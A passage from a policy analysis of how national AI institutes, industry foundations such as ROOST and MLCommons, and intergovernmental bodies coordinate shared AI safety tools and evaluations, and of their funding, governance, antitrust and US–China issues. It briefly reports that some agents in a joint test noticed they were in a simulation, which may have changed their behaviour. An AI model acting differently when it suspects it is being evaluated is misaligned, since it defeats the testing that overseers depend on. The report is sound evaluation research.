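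Seah and colleagues found that two automatic judges disagreed with people more often than the judge in the language test had. Disagreement ranged from 15 to 36% for one judge and from 23 to 41% for the other across languages, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Translation was also harder, because the teams had to translate parts of the tools' code. If someone changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved.

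The two tests used different models, tasks and mixes of languages, so the lower pass rates for agents only hint that agents are harder to make safe. Both reports emphasize methods over scores, and the institutes improved their methods from one exercise to the next. For example, in the agent test they added a second judge and kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in, to avoid influencing the reviewers. A follow-up by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), used 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, in more realistic conditions.

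### Who could repeat the tests

A joint test is more useful to a member that can run it again when the next model appears. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published records of all three exercises to see what each institute had done. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran some tests of their own. The paper found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

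Kenya's contribution grew from reviewing Kiswahili answers in the language test to writing ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, covering schemes such as phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks with its own framework and scoring tools. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. Kenya gained some authority over design but, as far as the records show, none over infrastructure.

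Canada was in much the same position, so poverty alone doesn't explain this. The records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Whatever the reason, if Singapore lost interest, Kenya would still have its ten fraud tasks but perhaps no means of running them. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the whole Network after July 2025. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the exercise. That would make joint tests slower and more expensive, but more countries would be able to continue alone.

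### American interests and common methods

The Network wants internationally recognised ways of measuring AI, and it wrote its guide for evaluators both inside and outside its membership. CAISI gave a different purpose for its own participation, which is to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Commerce Department has also told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

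Aims like these may be what keeps CAISI funded. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's total budget by about 28%, not counting projects added by Congress. NIST officials justified the increase by citing the global adoption of American AI, dominance over foreign competitors, and the need to analyse leading Chinese models as well as cyber, chemical and biological threats. A request to fund test suites for the whole world would probably not do as well in a year of cuts.

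Congress has used similar language in a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, which lists continued American leadership in AI among its purposes, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need.

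The British case weakens the argument that only rivalry attracts funding. Britain spends about eight times as much, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the Network by saying that trust is the foundation of progress. His government's announcement linked that trust to AI adoption, new jobs and business opportunities. These are also national interests, but several countries can pursue them at once without any of them losing.

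How much the American aims matter depends on what CAISI contributes. When it shares a method, its interests mostly align with everyone else's. The Network's guide builds on NIST's draft guidance, so the United States gained influence by sharing its work, and an evaluator in Shanghai can use the guide too. That influence could be misused, much as Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors using telecommunications standards they had shaped. But anyone can inspect a written method, and if they find a bias in it, they can object or write another.

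Inspection helps much less when CAISI judges a particular model. Chinese developers have good reason to doubt a verdict from a body that the US government funds partly to keep American AI ahead, and they can't easily check the verdict if it rests on secret questions or classified tests. American companies have a different reason for doubt, since critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that closeness to the White House could lead the center to soften its findings to please the industry. Others expect that closeness to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would not make up for lost credibility abroad.

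### A pooled fund for research

The Alignment Project, which the British institute runs, is the clearest example of an institute raising money from others. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft also joined, helping to bring the total to £27 million, or an average of £450,000 per project.

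The fund partly avoids the free-rider problem because the British government committed first. A company that joins can see that the work will go ahead, and it gains some influence and goodwill for a sum that is small by its standards. The drawback is that companies pay for research into problems with their own products. That is less worrying for basic research, which other scientists can check, than it would be for a test used to decide whether one of their models is safe.

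The fund pays for research rather than upkeep, so it might not support the people who maintain a test suite. Alignment research also tends to spill over into AI capabilities, so a government concerned about relative gains would find this kind of pooled fund harder to share with a rival than one for translating test questions.

### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association was introduced internationally in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It resembles a network of existing institutions more than a British-style institute. Participants include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. One of its main purposes is to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to.

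The association can plausibly commit its members' own work. Its researchers could comment on the Network's guide, run a published test on a Chinese model and explain why their score differs, or write Mandarin questions for a shared benchmark. None of this requires China to join the Network. Several participants have their own skilled researchers and computing power, so in Adan and colleagues' terms they could run the tests as well as supply the questions.

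The association can't make commitments for the Chinese state. Regulators decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public, and important data may leave the country only if it passes a government security assessment. The association has no evident power to make a company hand over an unreleased model, or to promise that officials won't use a flaw that a foreign partner reports. An agreement between the association and CAISI would therefore be lopsided. CAISI speaks for a government department and can arrange access to several leading American models. The Chinese side could offer expertise and good faith, but would have to ask several ministries for anything more.

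### How the institutes do at the five jobs

Institutes set priorities for technical work reasonably well because they see many models and know where tests fail. The Network's choices also reflect what its members can agree on. Its language test addressed one of the gaps that François and colleagues listed, but the five harms it tested did not include child safety. The Network tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu, but Chinese and Indian evaluators had no vote.

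The institutes' record on funding is mixed. A government can pay for something that benefits everyone without waiting for users to contribute, as Britain did with Inspect. But CAISI's funding needs regular approval from Congress, and an institute's purpose can change with a new minister or president. The Alignment Project shows that outside money can follow public money. The joint tests, by contrast, seem to have relied on whatever staff and computing power each member could spare.

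The institutes are best at building and maintaining tools. Britain has maintained Inspect for more than two years, and Singapore put the prompts and scoring methods from the language test into Moonshot for anyone to use. Institutes can also easily bring in outside experts. For the language test, Australia drew on five research organisations and companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

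Government institutes have a harder time deciding who gets access when a tool can't be fully public. An institute can guard secret test questions well, perhaps better than anyone else, but it can't refuse its own government's order to withhold them from a rival. If CAISI held the hidden tasks in the banking suite, a Chinese developer would need the US Commerce Department's permission to be tested. The British institute might be more acceptable to China, but it still belongs to an American ally.

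An institute's ability to vouch depends largely on the audience. A bank in London or Sydney would probably trust a careful report from any of the ten institutes. A regulator in Beijing might accept a score that Chinese researchers had reproduced with a public tool, but would almost certainly not accept a certificate from CAISI. Even between friendly countries, the joint tests are too rough to certify anything yet. With 156 tasks and one run, a difference of two percentage points between two agents is only about three tasks.

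## Companies and non-profit foundations as coordinators

Companies and private foundations also fund and build shared safety tools. They don't need a parliament to renew their budgets, and a foundation can admit members whose governments would never join the same network. But much of the money comes from companies that make or use AI, and those companies tend to pay for what they themselves need.

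### The founding of ROOST

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that gives away software for keeping online services safe. It launched with $28 million at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. Its founding partners included the companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Its philanthropic backers included the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and several bodies linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. More than a dozen launch partners also joined, including Microsoft, Mozilla and Wikimedia.

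Camille François, ROOST's president, was also lead author of the Columbia Convening's proceedings, and ROOST grew out of work at Columbia University. Its founders therefore knew the Convening's list of gaps well, so ROOST's choice of projects isn't independent evidence that the list is right.

### Three tools and their users

Discord built Osprey for its own safety team and then donated it. The program checks a stream of events, such as new accounts and messages, against rules the team has written. A rule might flag an hour-old account that has sent the same link to 50 strangers. The social network Bluesky runs more than 45 million events a day through Osprey, which leads to over 100,000 enforcement actions, according to ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*.

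Coop handles cases that need human review. It sorts flagged content into queues, shows reviewers the surrounding conversation and records their decisions. It can also send reports of child sexual abuse material directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. ROOST bought the underlying software from the company Cove and released version 1.0 in June 2026. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* says that one unnamed user, a company with tens of millions of customers, expects to cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. This is only one company's estimate, but it suggests how much smaller services might save.

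The third tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, is an AI model OpenAI released with ROOST in late 2025. It judges content by a policy each organisation writes for itself, rather than by fixed categories, and explains its decision. Separate policies would have helped with the differences in national law that complicated the Network's language test. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of copies people have already downloaded, but OpenAI has no duty to release a successor. OpenAI has also published sample policies on teenagers' safety through ROOST, but says they don't include all of its internal policies and safeguards.

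### Who decides the roadmap

François says that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization", so a company can't get a vote by paying a fee. Companies still have a good deal of influence through their employees on its board. In mid-2026, Discord's chief legal officer co-chaired the board with a director from the Hewlett Foundation, and a child-safety leader from Google was also a member, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*.

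The board appoints a Technical Design Committee, which sets the overall direction. An engineering leader from Roblox and ROOST's own chief technology officer chair it, and its other members have included staff from OpenAI, Google, Bluesky and GitHub. Each project has maintainers who plan the details and decide which code to accept. ROOST's *Project Roles* describes the right to fork as a "very real check" on ROOST's control. This check works better for ROOST than it would for Linux, because Discord and Bluesky have engineers who already run Osprey daily and could carry on without ROOST.

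ROOST also asks outsiders what they want. Shen invited comments on a first draft in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, before development sped up, and ROOST keeps a public wish list for requests it can't take on. To plan the next version of Osprey, ROOST staff watched analysts at Discord and Bluesky work. The analysts struggled to change rules because each change required editing code, so ROOST gave priority to an interface that requires no coding. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but ROOST learns most about the companies that already use it.

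Upkeep may be harder than planning. In May 2026, fifteen months after the launch, ROOST said it hadn't yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. Volunteers, contractors and companies' own staff had done much of the work. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen thanked 19 contributors, ten of them new. Inspect has had far more over its lifetime, but Osprey is younger and has a narrower audience, so the gap isn't a sign of failure. Still, a few departures could hurt Osprey.

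### Child safety and the other gaps

Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) presented ROOST mainly as a child-safety project. Child safety is one item on the Convening's list, and the need is growing. ROOST reports that the American clearinghouse received 77% more reports of adults enticing children online in the first half of 2025.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, so funders such as Discord and Roblox would need software for this even if nobody else did. They resemble the developer in the earlier example that valued a test suite at 13 and built it for itself. Few companies are under similar pressure to publish a test of whether an AI agent will hide a suspicious bank transfer.

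Even within child safety, ROOST has not provided the tool that was hardest to find, an open classifier that detects new abuse images. Coop connects to software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list of known images, so it can still miss new ones. Shen mentions "repeated pleas" from users for such a classifier, and the roadmap calls it an urgent need, but ROOST has decided not to create detection models itself. Building one in the open would be difficult, because the training images are illegal to possess in most countries and offenders could use a public classifier to find out what it misses. In November 2026 ROOST announced a study of how accurate existing detection tools are, which should at least show developers where those tools fall short.

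ROOST has made some progress on the rest of the list. It has published a guide to choosing open safety models and holds regular office hours where developers can ask for help. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, signed a partnership with ROOST in 2026 to build safeguards for young people in distress who turn to chatbots. Mila (2026) says that general content filters aren't designed to detect the signals that matter in these conversations. The partners plan to work on violent extremism and child exploitation later.

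ROOST's tools are still weak on language, shared definitions of harm, and AI agents. According to the roadmap, many safety tools are built on the assumption that users are North American. Coop's built-in reporting goes to an American centre, although ROOST plans to support a format for hotlines in other countries. Each organisation can write its own policy instead of having to adopt OpenAI's definitions, but organisations that measure harm by different policies can't compare their results. ROOST's tools mostly protect services that host people's posts and messages, and none of its main projects tests whether an AI agent is safe to use.

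Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, pointed out that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing from ROOST's launch and that small organisations may lack the skills to adapt its tools. Some can manage, such as Kyodo, a small messaging service that now uses Coop. It is less clear how many have tried and given up.

### Three other kinds of private body

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund of more than $10 million, paid for by the four founders and by philanthropists. The fund has made two rounds of grants and chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals. It is less than a third the size of the British institute's Alignment Project, although the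 companies have far larger resources than the British government's AI budget. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund directly, so an association of AI companies chooses who gets money to study AI companies' models.

The Frontier Model Forum's members can pool knowledge that outsiders don't have about how their own systems fail. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. They have also drafted a common scale for rating how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is, and the Forum is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026. A scale like this could have been useful in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about what one such failure meant.

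MLCommons, an American consortium, grew out of a project that measured the speed of AI hardware. Alibaba and Baidu were among its founding members in 2020. It has more than 125 members and affiliates, including companies and universities, and relies largely on membership dues. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, appeared in December 2024 and covers 12 kinds of harm. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official tests, and grades a system by comparing it with a set of reference models.

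Singapore's media and technology regulator launched the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 and owns it. At the start, seven "premier" members set its direction: the regulator, a company owned by Singapore's state investor, and five American companies (Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce). More than 60 ordinary members also joined, including the Chinese company SenseTime, which had been on the US Entity List since 2019. The foundation maintains Moonshot, the test platform that the Network used, and worked with MLCommons on a Chinese version of AILuminate.

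| | Money | Members | Main output | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOST | $28 million at launch from companies and philanthropists | None; it has partners and an appointed board | Osprey, Coop, open safety models | No mainland company among the launch partners |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies; a separate research fund of over $10 million | Six American companies | Research grants, shared threat information, common guidance | None |
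| MLCommons | Largely membership dues | More than 125 members and affiliates | AILuminate | Alibaba and Baidu were founding members |
| AI Verify Foundation | Singapore's government and company members | Seven premier and over 60 ordinary members at launch | AI Verify and Moonshot test software | SenseTime was an ordinary member at launch |

The two bodies with Chinese members produce tests that many companies can use, while the Forum handles confidential information about the most advanced models. This is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues, who rate sensitive information as harder for rivals to share than common procedures. But SenseTime initially had no say in the foundation's direction. Its position was like Kenya's in the Network, except that it could use the published software on its own computers.

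### A standards body without a government behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with more authority than the Forum. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. The companies hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan's summary of a report in The Information (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors.

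Its model is FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency oversees it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support. Without that oversight, a developer that dislikes a standard could presumably stay out or leave.

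The plan also worries some competitors. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers will have little part in writing rules that may later apply to them. Others doubt that it will change much, because companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation.

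### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A single company can also direct resources to a common problem without forming an association. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's competitor Google. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

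When developers build models to find flaws, only the best model matters, so it made sense for the company with a strong one to act first. Repairing the flaws depends on many more people, and Anthropic said in the same month that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Many of the flaws had probably been found recently, so maintainers had had little time to respond. Even so, the backlog suggests that the shortage of help is in fixing flaws rather than finding them. A maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, test the change and release it. Users then have to install it. Many open-source maintainers do this work in their spare time. AI can also draft the fix, but someone who knows the program still has to check it, and Catalini and colleagues described a shortage of this kind of human checking.

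By contrast, the original offer included up to 25 times as much in model credits as in donations. Credits help maintainers who can use them to produce tested repairs, but others need money for staff. A coordinator that wanted more repairs could require each report to include a proposed fix, or pay people to work through the backlog for the most widely used programs.

A long backlog is also a security risk when states compete. A spy could learn of any unfixed flaw that several organisations know about, and China's two-day reporting rule requires Chinese companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products. Finding so many flaws at once may therefore help attackers before it helps users, although leaving them for attackers to find with their own models wouldn't be safe either.

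The same problem could affect tests of AI systems. A shared test suite that finds a hundred ways to mislead banking agents will do little good if the agents' developers have time to correct only five.

### When joint safety work looks like a cartel

Companies that pool safety work are often competitors, and American law limits what competitors may agree on. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

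Five developers who pay for a banking test suite and publish it would probably face the rule of reason, and they'd have a good defence. The legal risk grows if they agree on what to do with the results. Felstead discusses a proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. How a court would see this depends on the arrangement:

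- If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- A contract to pause together could count as a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing its benefits.
- The companies could each hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever it reports a failure, including a rival's. This would still be risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give them a better argument for the rule of reason.
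- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Good intentions are no defence to price fixing. If two developers agreed on a minimum price so that both could afford safety research, a court could still find the agreement illegal.

Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can prevent useful cooperation even when the companies would win. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024. Later that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less guidance. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, so support from federal officials can't remove all the risk.

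Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government of their project pay ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. In 2015 Congress also exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats under certain conditions, and it could write a similar exemption for information about AI accidents and failed safeguards. It would be quicker for companies to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular project, though its answer doesn't bind the states or private parties.

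There is a good case that companies exaggerate how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, the Forum's six members share information about threats, and three of them are now designing common standards. They have done all this without a special antitrust exemption. Most American antitrust cases are also decided under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Companies have other reasons to keep safety work to themselves, such as trade secrets and the cost of engineers' time, and they may cite antitrust law because it sounds more respectable.

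For shared tools, the critics are mostly right. A published test suite or a common format for accident reports doesn't limit anybody's output, and lawyers can keep prices and product plans out of the discussion. The fear of antitrust law is much better founded for an agreement to delay new models. Antitrust law also protects developers outside the group. If the Standards Authority wrote a test that only its founders could afford to pass, an excluded developer might need that law to challenge it. A narrow exemption for tests and accident reports would preserve this protection, while a general one for "AI safety" might remove it.

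### Whether a private body is more neutral than a state

A private body has some advantages with Chinese users. ROOST's stated aim is to make safety software freely available to everyone, whereas CAISI has orders to promote American dominance in AI standards. A foundation can also admit companies without asking their governments to sign anything. The Agentic AI Foundation, which works on common standards for connecting AI agents, had 305 members by October 2026, and the Chinese company Ant Group had just joined at its Gold level (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its standards are public, which makes membership easier than it would be for a group that shares secret tests.

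But the Forum and MLCommons are American, so they must follow US sanctions and export controls. These rules also limit what the American members of Singapore's foundation may give to SenseTime.

Chinese officials would also find it hard to regard ROOST as neutral because of the people and money behind it. Its board includes Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Jamil Jaffer, who founded a national security institute at an American university. François thanks the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's think tank on American competitiveness in technology, for its support. Nothing suggests that any of them have tried to keep ROOST's tools from Chinese users, but a cautious official in Beijing would probably still consider these ties before examining the code.

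Commercial interests are a separate problem. CAISI has a reason to favour American companies as a group, but the Forum's members have reasons to favour themselves over other companies, including American ones. Philanthropic money and partners in other countries can reduce this bias. ROOST and Mila signed their agreement at a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, with public support from French and Canadian ministers. The agreement made ROOST less dependent on American companies, although it remains just as Western.

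For published software, a private body is probably somewhat more acceptable to rival countries than a government institute. A developer in Hangzhou can read Osprey's code, run it on the company's own computers and change it without trusting anyone on the board. But an American foundation has little advantage over an American agency when the test questions are hidden, because the US government can order either one to withhold them.

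### The five jobs in private hands

Private bodies set priorities well for the organisations that use their tools, because those organisations quickly tell them when something doesn't work. They do this less well for people who aren't customers or partners. ROOST's public wish list helps, but someone still has to fund the items on it. A foundation could reserve part of its budget for needs that no funder has itself, such as tests in languages with few paying users.

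Companies can raise money quickly, as ROOST and Glasswing showed. The amounts are small compared with what the companies spend on AI, and they tend to announce funding for new projects rather than for the salaries of people who maintain old ones. Membership dues are steadier than a launch donation, which may partly explain how MLCommons has kept going since 2020.

Companies and foundations are strongest at building and maintaining tools that a company already needs. Osprey had worked at Discord before anyone else depended on it, and a donation of tested code is worth more than a grant to start from nothing. But Discord's needs shaped the software, so much of ROOST's work since then has gone into making it usable for smaller teams.

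On *access*, open tools again cause the fewest problems. When a tool can't be open, the company that owns it decides alone who can use it. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and someone in China who maintained an important program had no right to be included. MLCommons handles hidden test questions better, because a consortium with many members holds them instead of one developer. Any developer can have its system tested on the same questions, as long as American law permits it.

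The source of funding matters most when a coordinator is *vouching for quality*. Users have reason to doubt a safety certificate from a body that the tested companies fund and run. MLCommons reduces this doubt with hidden prompts and a common grading method, and the planned Standards Authority could reduce it by certifying auditors it doesn't employ. Chinese researchers would still have to repeat the test to satisfy a regulator in Beijing, and they would need prompts that someone is allowed to give them.

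## Intergovernmental organisations as coordinators

National institutes and private foundations each have to obey one government's laws, which is a problem for users in a rival country. Several governments can set up an organisation together so that none of them controls it alone. For safety tools, the closest thing to a worldwide coordinator of this kind is the Trusted AI Commons, which came out of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its founders want it to be a collection of tools that any country can use.

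### A repository with an Indian secretariat

The idea came from the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. According to CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, members of the group met researchers, companies and civil society to discuss whether people, particularly in the Global South (broadly, developing countries), needed an open repository of datasets, benchmarks and tools. The group then wrote a framework. According to a summary by CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, the framework starts from the observation that countries largely agree on principles for responsible AI, but many lack the resources, technical support and institutions to apply them.

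The Commons would be a federated repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In a federated repository, each tool usually stays with the organisation that made it, and users can look for them all in one place. A country can adapt the tools to its own rules without having to accept anyone else's.

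India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the resources. Members take on no liability and have no duty to use the tools.

If the banking suite is in the Commons, a regulator in Lagos can download it, replace the American reporting threshold with Nigeria's, and test an agent that a local bank wants to buy. CPPR gives a similar example, in which Nigeria or Tanzania uses shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system is fair before the government buys it. This is a real gain for a regulator that would otherwise have no test. But if the suite stops working with the next generation of agents, nobody at the Commons is responsible for repairing it, so the regulator depends on the original makers, as it would without the Commons.

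India has promoted collections like this before. Basu (2026) calls this "repository diplomacy" in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*. India launched a repository of digital public services during its G20 presidency, and at the United Nations it has pushed for a portal where countries can share information on cybersecurity. Basu argues that such projects let India lead the Global South without taking a side that might offend a partner. He considers the results so far modest and warns that listing good practices does not replace the technology transfer and funding needed to develop them.

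This criticism is only partly fair to the Commons. Inspect and Moonshot already exist, and a list is of some use to a regulator who has never heard of them. But several of the gaps that François and colleagues found were tools that hardly anyone had built, such as an open benchmark for child safety, and a repository can't list those.

Keeping the list accurate will also take work. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) examine the Global AI Impact Commons, a sister project from the same summit, which collects examples of AI that has helped people. They expect maintenance to be its main difficulty and say it could become an unreliable archive without permanent staff and stable funding. Their think tank, Carnegie India, advised the group that designed the project, so they wanted it to succeed. A collection of safety tools probably needs even more attention,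 because the false reassurance an outdated test can give is worse than the time readers waste on an outdated success story.

### Ninety countries and twenty-two

The summit produced two lists of supporters that are easy to confuse. The longer one is for the summit's general declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, including the United States and China, as endorsing it, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. In one sentence of the declaration, the endorsers recognise the development of the "voluntary and non-binding" Commons.

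Governments gave up nothing by signing the declaration. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI", yet his government endorsed the text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, dismissed it as generic voluntary promises and said that American support showed how well it suited the industry. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading, in which Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global bodies. Both readings fit the evidence, and voluntary cooperation may be nearly enough for a repository of published tools.

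Governments also had to change their wording to agree. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India counted references to "AI safety" in the declarations of the four global AI summits and found 15 in 2023, 14 in 2024, six in 2025 and none in New Delhi, where governments wrote of "secure and trusted AI" instead. The researchers call the working group's proposal an "AI Safety Commons", so the repository seems to have been renamed for the same reason as the Network.

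The second list names those who endorsed the Commons itself. According to CPPR, it had 22 countries and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, by the end of the summit. The United States was absent from the list. CPPR names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom but not the other 15 countries, and it remains unclear whether China is one of them. If it is, the Commons would be a rare place where Chinese and Western officials work on safety tools together. If not, Chinese developers could still use anything published there, but might have no say in the steering group.

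Five of the seven named countries also belong to the Network. Two of those, Britain and Singapore, maintain the main public test platforms, so the Commons has tools to offer from the start. Beijing may be wary of India as host because India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for chips and AI, at the same summit. But Basu notes that India has voted for both American and Russian cybersecurity resolutions at the UN, so it has some practice working with both sides.

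It is also unclear how much of the repository exists. In March, Basu described India's repositories as works in progress, and at the end of April Singh and colleagues still described the safety repository as a proposal by the working group.

### The OECD's open call

The OECD already runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, in which the World Privacy Forum found many faulty measures. The catalogue also lets people who have used a tool describe how it worked for them, and links each account to that tool.

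On 17 February, the OECD presented the catalogue at the New Delhi summit and launched an open call for more open-source tools that assess, measure or monitor the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Its partners at the session were the summit's organisers, Mozilla, ROOST, the UK AI Security Institute and the French company Mistral AI, according to *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The call ran until 31 March, and its organisers promised to list and publicise the tools they selected and use the submissions to help shape the Commons.

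This division of work is sensible because the OECD has a permanent staff and a working catalogue, so the Commons doesn't have to start with an empty one. But the organisers offered publicity rather than money. Publicity gives an engineer with a finished tool a reason to respond, but not someone who would need a year's salary to build a child-safety benchmark.

User reports can help catch some faults in a tool. If the Lagos regulator reports that the banking suite crashes on long conversations, the next user will know. But the regulator is less likely to notice if the suite measures the wrong thing, because a faulty fairness metric can run without errors and produce a plausible number. That may be how so many faulty metrics got into the catalogue.

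### The Shanghai organisation

China has gone further than India in one respect, by creating an organisation through a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Under the agreement, it will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote international cooperation so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

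Ten founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization are African and 12 are Asian, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela signed from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia from Europe. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. China had just become the first of them to ratify, and the organisation was not yet fully operational.

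Beijing presents WAICO as an answer to unequal access. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that at the opening of the World AI Conference, the day after the signing, Xi Jinping said WAICO responded to the call of the Global South. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, a remark that could apply to Washington, Beijing or the industry.

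Critics doubt that WAICO has much substance. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes that China put "World" in the organisation's name but left out the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among policy experts a week after the signing. Speakers there called WAICO more an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western and few African participants.

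The point about Africa looks weak, since African countries made up more than a third of the original signatories. The point about commitments is stronger. Xinhua's two reports describe an agreement on principles and aims, and mention no test suites, budgets or rules on who may use what. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe AI among WAICO's objectives. WAICO could build safety tools under either objective, but it has only just begun, and Chinese officials have so far talked mainly about partnerships and training.

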